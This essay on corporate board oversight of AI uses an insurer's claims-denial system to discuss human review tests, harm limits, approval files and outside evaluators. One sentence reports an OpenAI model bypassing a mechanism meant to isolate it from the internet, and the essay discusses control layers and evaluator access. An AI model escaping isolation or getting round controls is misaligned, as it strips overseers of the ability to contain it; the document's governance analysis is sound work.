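On 29 September 2026, Donald Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the president's preferred term for AI. It covers companies that train and deploy frontier models, the most capable AI models. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the four layers of control it calls for:

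1. Internal controls monitor what the models can do and whether they behave as intended, and keep them from hacking into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that somebody fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees the other layers, receives their reports and ensures that the company fixes what they find.

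The board committee gives directors more to do than approve a policy. It hears from both the auditors and the managers who run the controls, so it can learn about problems that those managers might prefer to leave out. Deutscher (2026), in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*, notes that the companies had already adopted several of the practices, and that OpenAI had them in place when one of its models bypassed a mechanism meant to isolate it from the internet. A committee that only confirmed that each layer existed would not have prevented the bypass.

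The accord is voluntary. Mascellino reports that it creates no new regulatory requirements, although Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) says it "mandates" the four layers. Trump called it "morally binding". Basu's *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026) reports that it refers only vaguely to future laws and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, described it as "a start".

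It also leaves out who may act as an auditor, what makes one independent and how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, argues that two companies could therefore meet the same commitment with assessments of very different quality. A company might hire a firm that helped design the controls, or agree on a scope so narrow that it excludes the main risks. The omission is real, though Desai runs a company that sells AI assessments and would benefit from stricter rules.

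The insurer is not a party to the accord, but it might buy a claims agent built on a signatory's model and receive a favourable audit report with it. Desai suggests checking the assessor's identity and expertise and the scope of the work. That scope will almost certainly exclude the insurer's own reviewers, because the accord covers the developer's controls and not the customer's staff who use the model.

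### Does requiring human oversight make things worse?

Ben Green, who studies the use of algorithms in government, thinks laws requiring human oversight can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 such policies. Some prohibit fully automated decisions, some require that officials remain free to overrule the algorithm, and others require officials' involvement to be "meaningful".

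Green argues that people mostly cannot provide the oversight these policies expect of them. They defer to algorithms when they shouldn't, override them when they shouldn't, and do not reliably improve when they receive explanations. Yet the promise of a human check makes it acceptable for a government to use an algorithm that would otherwise look too inaccurate or unfair for the job. A policy meant to protect people from bad algorithms can therefore make governments more likely to use them. When an algorithm causes harm, the agency and the vendor can blame the official who was supposed to catch the mistake.

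Green proposes to reverse the burden of proof. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all for a given decision and produce evidence that the proposed form of oversight works. The public could then examine the justification, and the agency could proceed only after a democratic body approved it. The agency could not cite human oversight as a reason to adopt an algorithm that people cannot oversee effectively.

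The Robodebt scheme, in which many staff processed debt notices without proper review, fits Green's argument well. The evidence for the argument's first step is more mixed. In some tasks, people and AI together outperform either alone, especially when the people are better judges than the AI. This supports Green's demand for evidence for each use, but not the assumption that oversight always fails.

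Other scholars accept much of the diagnosis but would repair oversight instead. Johann Laux (2023), in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, assumes that overseers may be incompetent or have bad incentives. Democracies face the same problem with officials and address it through limited terms, shared decisions, published reasons and courts. Laux would apply similar principles to AI overseers. At the insurer, this could mean rotating reviewers, having two of them decide the most serious denials, and letting an outside body examine their decisions.

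Levitina would also bring the reviewers into the organisation's governance. The organisation would set standards for their skills and performance, and assess them in the data protection impact assessment that the GDPR already requires for automated decisions. Levitina builds on work by Guillermo Lazcoz and Paul De Hert, who see human intervention as a way to hold organisations accountable, since the organisation remains responsible for the decision whatever the algorithm recommends. On this view, dropping the requirement for human intervention because reviewers often fail would remove one of the few points at which an affected person can demand an answer.

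The two sides are closer than they seem. An impact assessment comes before the processing starts, so if it included a real test of the reviewers, it would supply much of the evidence that Green wants. They disagree about what to do when that evidence is missing or bad. Green would not let the agency use such oversight to justify adopting the algorithm. Those who would repair oversight tend to add training, standards and further checks, which may work but can also become checklist items that nobody tests. Levitina calls this danger "compliance washing".

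Green's rule may also do harm. If the existing human process is slow and often wrong, waiting for proof may leave people worse off than using an imperfect system. An agency can reduce this harm by gathering the proof in a parallel run of a month or two. Green wrote about governments, whose decisions people cannot avoid by going elsewhere. A patient in the middle of treatment can rarely change insurers either, so the argument also applies to some private companies, although these companies have no equivalent of democratic approval.

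### What the rules leave unmeasured

| Rule | What an organisation or board must have | What it must measure about human review |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, from December 2027 at the earliest | A system that people can oversee, competent reviewers and sometimes a written assessment | No set detection rate or review time |
| GDPR and UK data protection law | A reviewer with real influence over the decision | No set figure, though a court may ask what the reviewer did |
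| Delaware's duty of oversight | A good-faith effort to inform the board and respond to warnings | Nothing specific |
| PRA principles | Limits on model risk, regular reports and documented overrides | The model's performance, but not the errors reviewers miss |
| White House Accord | Controls, an outside assessment and a board committee (all voluntary) | Whether controls work, with no method or pass mark |

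Under the AI Act, a provider will have to test a high-risk system against metrics it has chosen in advance and state the system's accuracy in the instructions, but nobody will have to state the reviewer's accuracy. A regulator could reasonably say that people cannot "effectively" oversee a system if they miss most of its errors, and future technical standards might set a numerical threshold. Until then, the insurer could document its reviewers' training, authority and access to records even if they stop only 36% of wrong denials.

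The European Data Protection Supervisor's checklist recommends measuring how many planted errors reviewers detect, but it is a self-assessment tool for EU institutions. For most companies, no rule described here requires that test, so it will happen only if the board or management asks for it.

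## Turning the evidence into a decision

Once management has run the tests, the board has to decide whether the results are good enough. This is easier if the evidence is in one file and the directors have agreed beforehand how much harm they would accept.

### The approval file

Each item in the file should answer a specific question. A named person should vouch for the answer by signing it and taking responsibility if it proves wrong. The insurer's file might look like this:

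| Item | Question it answers | Who vouches for it |
|---|---|---|
| Defined use | Which claims may the system handle, and what may it do with them? | Head of claims |
| Failure chain and intervention points | Where can a named person still stop each serious failure, and how long does that person have? | Head of claims and chief medical officer |
| Measured error rate | How often was the system wrong in the parallel run, and in what ways? | Test coordinator |
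| Review test results | What share of seeded errors did reviewers stop in time, how many did the test use, and how often did reviewers change correct outputs? | Test coordinator |
| Staffing | Who reviews, for how many hours, and who covers nights, holidays and illness? | Finance director |
| Stop drill | How long did it take until no more letters could leave? | Test coordinator |
| Safeguards after a miss | What limits the harm, and could one cause disable several safeguards at once? | Chief medical officer and head of technology |
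| Legal position | Which duties apply, from when, and does any denial count as automated? | General counsel |
| Accountable executive | Who answers for the results, and does that person control the review budget? | Chief executive |

*Implementing AI Governance* (Sandlin, Ludwig and van Giffen, 2025), a guide for company directors, warns against "circular governance", in which the people being overseen set the terms of their own oversight. The test coordinator should therefore be able to speak to the board without going through the head of claims. The vendor doesn't vouch for anything in the file, because its accuracy figures, even if sound, don't measure how the insurer's reviewers perform on the insurer's claims.

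The defined use should be narrow enough for somebody to notice when the system is used for something else. For example, "Recommends approval or denial of treatment requests from adult members" would rule out using the same outputs to decide which hospitals to investigate for fraud, while "Supports claims handling" would cover almost anything.

### What to prove before launch

Some evidence can be gathered only once the system affects real patients, so a board that demanded all of it in advance could never approve a deployment. Management has to settle a question before launch if a wrong guess could cause irreversible harm, or harm that nobody would notice. It can settle the other questions during limited use.

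For the insurer, the first group includes the error rate, the detection rate, the time reviewers take, the stop drill and the legal position. The insurer can learn from limited use whether reviewers stay attentive after months of mostly correct recommendations, whether hospitals change how they write requests, and how well the system handles drugs that came out after the test.

A small launch, which managers sometimes offer instead of testing the reviewers, is a slow way to measure how many errors they miss. Suppose reviewers would miss 90 wrong denials a month at full scale under one version of the review and 120 under another. In a trial on 10% of claims, they would miss about nine a month under the first and 12 under the second. Chance can easily produce a difference of three, so the insurer might need several months to find out which version it had.

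### Setting a limit on residual harm

The limit is the number of harmful errors remaining after review that the board will accept in a given period. Directors should set it before they see the results, because if management has already reported 124 wrong denials a month, a limit of 125 will look sensible. The warning signs listed by Sandlin and colleagues include pilots without predetermined success thresholds and leaders who are reluctant to end pilots that perform badly.

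The board can start with the harm the organisation already does. During the parallel run, the insurer checks its staff's decisions as well as the system's. Suppose the staff wrongly deny 110 covered treatments a month. The original proposal would have led to 192 wrong denials a month even with human review, an increase of about 75%. The board sets a limit of 100, so that patients as a group end up slightly better off than now.

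A single total can hide the most serious errors. If reviewers miss 88 wrong denials, spread evenly across claims, about nine will concern urgent treatment. Directors might tolerate 79 delayed courses of physiotherapy but not nine missed infusions, so urgent claims need their own, much lower limit.

The board should compare the limit with the pessimistic end of the measured range, because a best estimate that only just meets the limit has roughly an even chance of being too optimistic. For the share of errors that reviewers catch, the pessimistic end is the lower one, since a lower share means more errors get through.

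### The insurer's figures

Suppose management redesigns the review. The old routing rule sent reviewers the 4,000 least confident recommendations and missed 30% of the wrong denials. But the system recommends only about 2,100 denials a month, so reviewers can look at every one. This raises coverage of wrong denials to 95%. In the remaining 5%, the system refuses part of a treatment and the software files the claim as an approval.

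Reviewers now spend 20 minutes on each denial instead of six, and check it against the hospital's full records. In the test they catch 80% of the seeded errors, act on 95% of those and finish 98% of the interventions in time:

*300 × (1 − 0.95 × 0.80 × 0.95 × 0.98) ≈ 88*

This is below the limit, but the size of the test matters:

| Evidence for 80% detection | Detection rate used | Wrong denials left | Within the limit of 100? |
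|---|---|---|---|
| Best estimate | 80% | 88 | Yes |
| Lower end with 50 seeded errors | 66% | 124 | No |
| Lower end with 400 seeded errors | 76% | 99 | Barely |

If the test used 50 errors, the board can't rule out 124 wrong denials a month, which is more than the staff make now. The evidence does not support approval, even though the best estimate passes.

With 400 seeded errors, the proposal passes by only one denial, and that result depends on other inputs that aren't exact. The parallel run found 300 wrong denials in a month, but the long-run average could be from about 270 to 330. Coverage might be 92% instead of 95%, which would raise the 99 to 105.

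The usual method is to square the uncertainty from each input, add the squares and take the square root. Assuming that every input is at its worst would be too harsh, because that is very unlikely. If the action and timeliness figures come from the same 400-error test, the usual method puts the upper end at about 104, slightly over the limit.

The new review also needs more staff. Reading 2,100 denials takes 700 hours a month, and phone calls add about 60 hours if reviewers doubt one in ten of the correct denials. Someone has to be on duty at all hours for urgent claims, which provides about 730 hours a month. That is slightly less than the 760 hours needed, so the insurer adds a second post on weekdays. The total is about 890 hours, or five and a half full-time jobs, compared with two and a half in the original proposal.

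Staff would need about 3,300 hours a month to decide every claim themselves, so the system still saves about 2,400 hours. If the business case was based on 400 hours of review, the projected saving was 2,900 hours. Directors should ask for the corrected figure before they vote.

### When to refuse

A board should refuse approval if the pessimistic estimate exceeds the limit and limited use could not contain the harm. It should also refuse if the stop drill fails, the law forbids the use, or nobody will vouch for an essential item in the file.

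EDPS treats constant correction by reviewers as a sign that a system is not ready for use, but gives no figure for how much correction is too much. The insurer's system is wrong in only 3% of its recommendations overall, but in about one in seven of its denials. That is a lot for reviewers to catch, and repairing the system may help more than reviewing its output more closely. If 60 of the 300 wrong denials come from missing pages, and the vendor adds a check that sends incomplete files to staff, the same review would leave about 70 wrong denials, with an upper end of about 84.

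In the other case, no person can act in time. If a hospital needs an answer within 10 minutes and a review takes 20, better training won't help. The board should not count human review as a safeguard here, and should ask whether an automatic one would be enough. For example, the insurer could let the system approve such requests but never deny them. If no adequate safeguard exists, the board should refuse that use, though it can still approve the system for less urgent claims.

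### Conditional and full approval

Conditional approval suits a proposal that has passed the essential tests but still raises questions that the organization can answer only by using the system. Each condition needs a measure, a date, an owner and a consequence. A condition such as "Management will continue to strengthen oversight" is inadequate because it has none of these.

The insurer's board, with results from 400 seeded errors, might approve the system on these conditions:

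1. Before launch, the vendor adds the check for missing pages, and reviewers take a new test in case the remaining errors are harder to spot.
2. A clinician phones the hospital before confirming any denial of urgent treatment. If nobody confirms it in time, the software approves the treatment.
3. For three months the system handles only 10% of claims, and staff outside the review team check every denial against hospital records.
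4. If they find more than 15 wrong denials in a month, the trial stops. At the limit of 100 the insurer would expect ten, and chance would produce more than 15 only about one month in 20.
5. The approval expires after four months unless the board votes to extend it.

The last condition matters because trials tend to become permanent. If the approval expires by default, management has to come back with results, and directors don't have to make the difficult decision to stop a system that is already running.

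Even full approval would not be permanent, and the board would grant it only if the pessimistic estimates met every limit, the trial had revealed no serious surprises, and the insurer had hired enough reviewers for all 10,000 claims.

### The cost of waiting

Managers may object that delay harms people too. If staff now make 110 wrong denials a month and the new system would leave 88, each month of delay means 22 more patients are wrongly refused. Patients also wait longer for an answer.

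This objection is sound when someone has measured both figures. It counts against the insurer's original proposal, where each month of delay would have spared 82 patients a wrong denial. It is also a weaker argument against a larger test than it first appears. Moving from 50 seeded errors to 400 might take another month and result in 22 more wrong denials. But if the true figure were 124, launching would add 14 a month, and the insurer might not find out until it had reassigned the staff who used to decide the claims.

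If the existing service were failing badly, for instance with patients waiting months for decisions, a board could reasonably start a small trial with weaker evidence, provided the trial excluded urgent denials.

### Comparing the system with the people it replaces

A related objection is that nobody asks the existing staff to prove they catch 80% of errors. The comparison with people is fair, and a board that demands perfection from a machine may keep a worse process. But both have to be tested on the same claims and against the same hospital records.

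Equal error totals can also hide different harms. Staff make scattered mistakes, as when one person misreads a date and another forgets an exclusion. A system can repeat one mistake in every similar claim, so its 100 wrong denials might all fall on patients who take the same drug. The insurer should therefore compare error rates by treatment type and patient group as well as overall.

Directors should also ask what the current process could achieve with the same improvements. A check for missing pages would help staff who decide claims themselves, and the insurer could add one without an AI system.

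### Directors without technical expertise

The Australian regulator found that many boards can't yet challenge management on AI, which suggests that some directors would struggle with this file. American boards may be no better prepared. In a 2025 survey that Sandlin and colleagues cite, only 21% of boards said they had audited where their company was using AI.

Much of the file takes less expertise to check than this implies. A director can compare 124 with 100, and can ask how many seeded errors the test used and who ran it. Training can help with the rest. Sandlin and colleagues describe a company whose directors responded to a simulated lawsuit over AI discrimination, which exposed gaps in the company's processes.

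Directors will find it harder to judge whether the seeded errors were realistic or whether the parallel run left out difficult claims. They need help with this from an adviser who reports to the board and whose fee doesn't depend on the system going ahead.

### What independent evaluators can add

Leading AI companies began giving outside evaluators much more access in the autumn of 2026. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) reports that in October the company started giving a team from METR access similar to an employee's. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings. The company can require redactions in categories agreed in advance, and it decides what falls into them.

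The first results came three weeks later, in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR was free to disclose the redactions and describe what was missing, so readers know how much they have to take on trust.

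Redaction did not prevent METR from disagreeing with Anthropic. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed an early warning threshold.

Evaluators with better access may see more that they can't publish. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under older terms that let Anthropic veto the whole review. Anthropic redacted nothing, but the reviewers had seen only the company's own report.

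OpenAI named four outside assessors on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Their terms vary:

- Apollo Research has six people inside the company for four months. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes its terms. OpenAI may not demand a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable. But Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently.
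- Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, has a six-week pilot and takes no payment. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that it can't publish results about models OpenAI uses only internally. The unredacted findings go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

Critics say this falls short of the "employee-like access" that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. The safety researcher Sydney Von Arx objects in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that no assessor can read the company's internal messages and that only two seem free to talk to employees. OpenAI replies that no standards exist yet for such assessments and that it expects to deepen the assessments. Transluce says its own access is not comparable to an employee's.

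Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that it is premature to talk of "verifying" developers' safety claims, because researchers have no agreed way to measure whether powerful AI systems might try to escape human control. Even an evaluator with full access would face this problem. Counting the wrong denials that get past a reviewer is much easier, so a board has less excuse for not knowing that number.

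None of these assessments covers the insurer's own claims department. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that many risks depend as much on the procedures and controls around a model as on the model itself.

The insurer can copy some of the terms, though. Its outside evaluator should choose which claims to examine, speak to reviewers without a manager present, and report any request for access that management refused. The board should receive the full report at the same time as management. The directors also have to act on it. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says of AI developers that evaluations may achieve little if their findings have little influence on decisions.

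### What reopens an approval

An approval covers a particular system in a particular role, and both can change. Erpenbach's *Board Oversight of AI* (July 2026) describes how a system can keep its approval, documents and place on the risk register while its practical role shifts. A tool meant to support decisions can end up making them because everyone defers to it. A model bought to summarise documents might start ranking them. A vendor's routine update can change how a system behaves while the paperwork still refers to the original authorisation.

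Erpenbach proposes a "functional continuity review", a periodic check that the system still influences the same decision, with the same risk, as when the board approved it. The review establishes what the system now does and who relies on it, whereas ordinary controls establish whether people followed the steps. The essay has no data on how often a system's role drifts, but the check takes little work. Once a quarter, somebody could ask the insurer's departments what they use the recommendations for and compare the answers with the defined use. If the fraud team has begun to rank hospitals by their number of denials, it is using the recommendations in a new way that nobody has tested.

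Reopening the approval after every software patch would swamp the board and teach it to wave changes through. Erpenbach limits this to material changes, and the insurer can divide the work. Management retests the review after each new model version and reports the result. The matter returns to the board if:

- the system takes on a new kind of claim, a new data source or a new power to act;
- another department starts to rely on its output;
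- the insurer changes vendor;
- wrong denials exceed a limit, or a stop drill fails;
- the number of reviewers or the time for each review falls below the approved level;
- monthly claims rise by more than 10%.

The last trigger is there because the limit is a number of patients, not a percentage. A review that leaves 88 wrong denials among 10,000 claims would leave about 100 among 11,400, even if the system and the reviewers performed as well as before. The reviewers would probably do worse, because they would have 14% more denials to read in the same hours.
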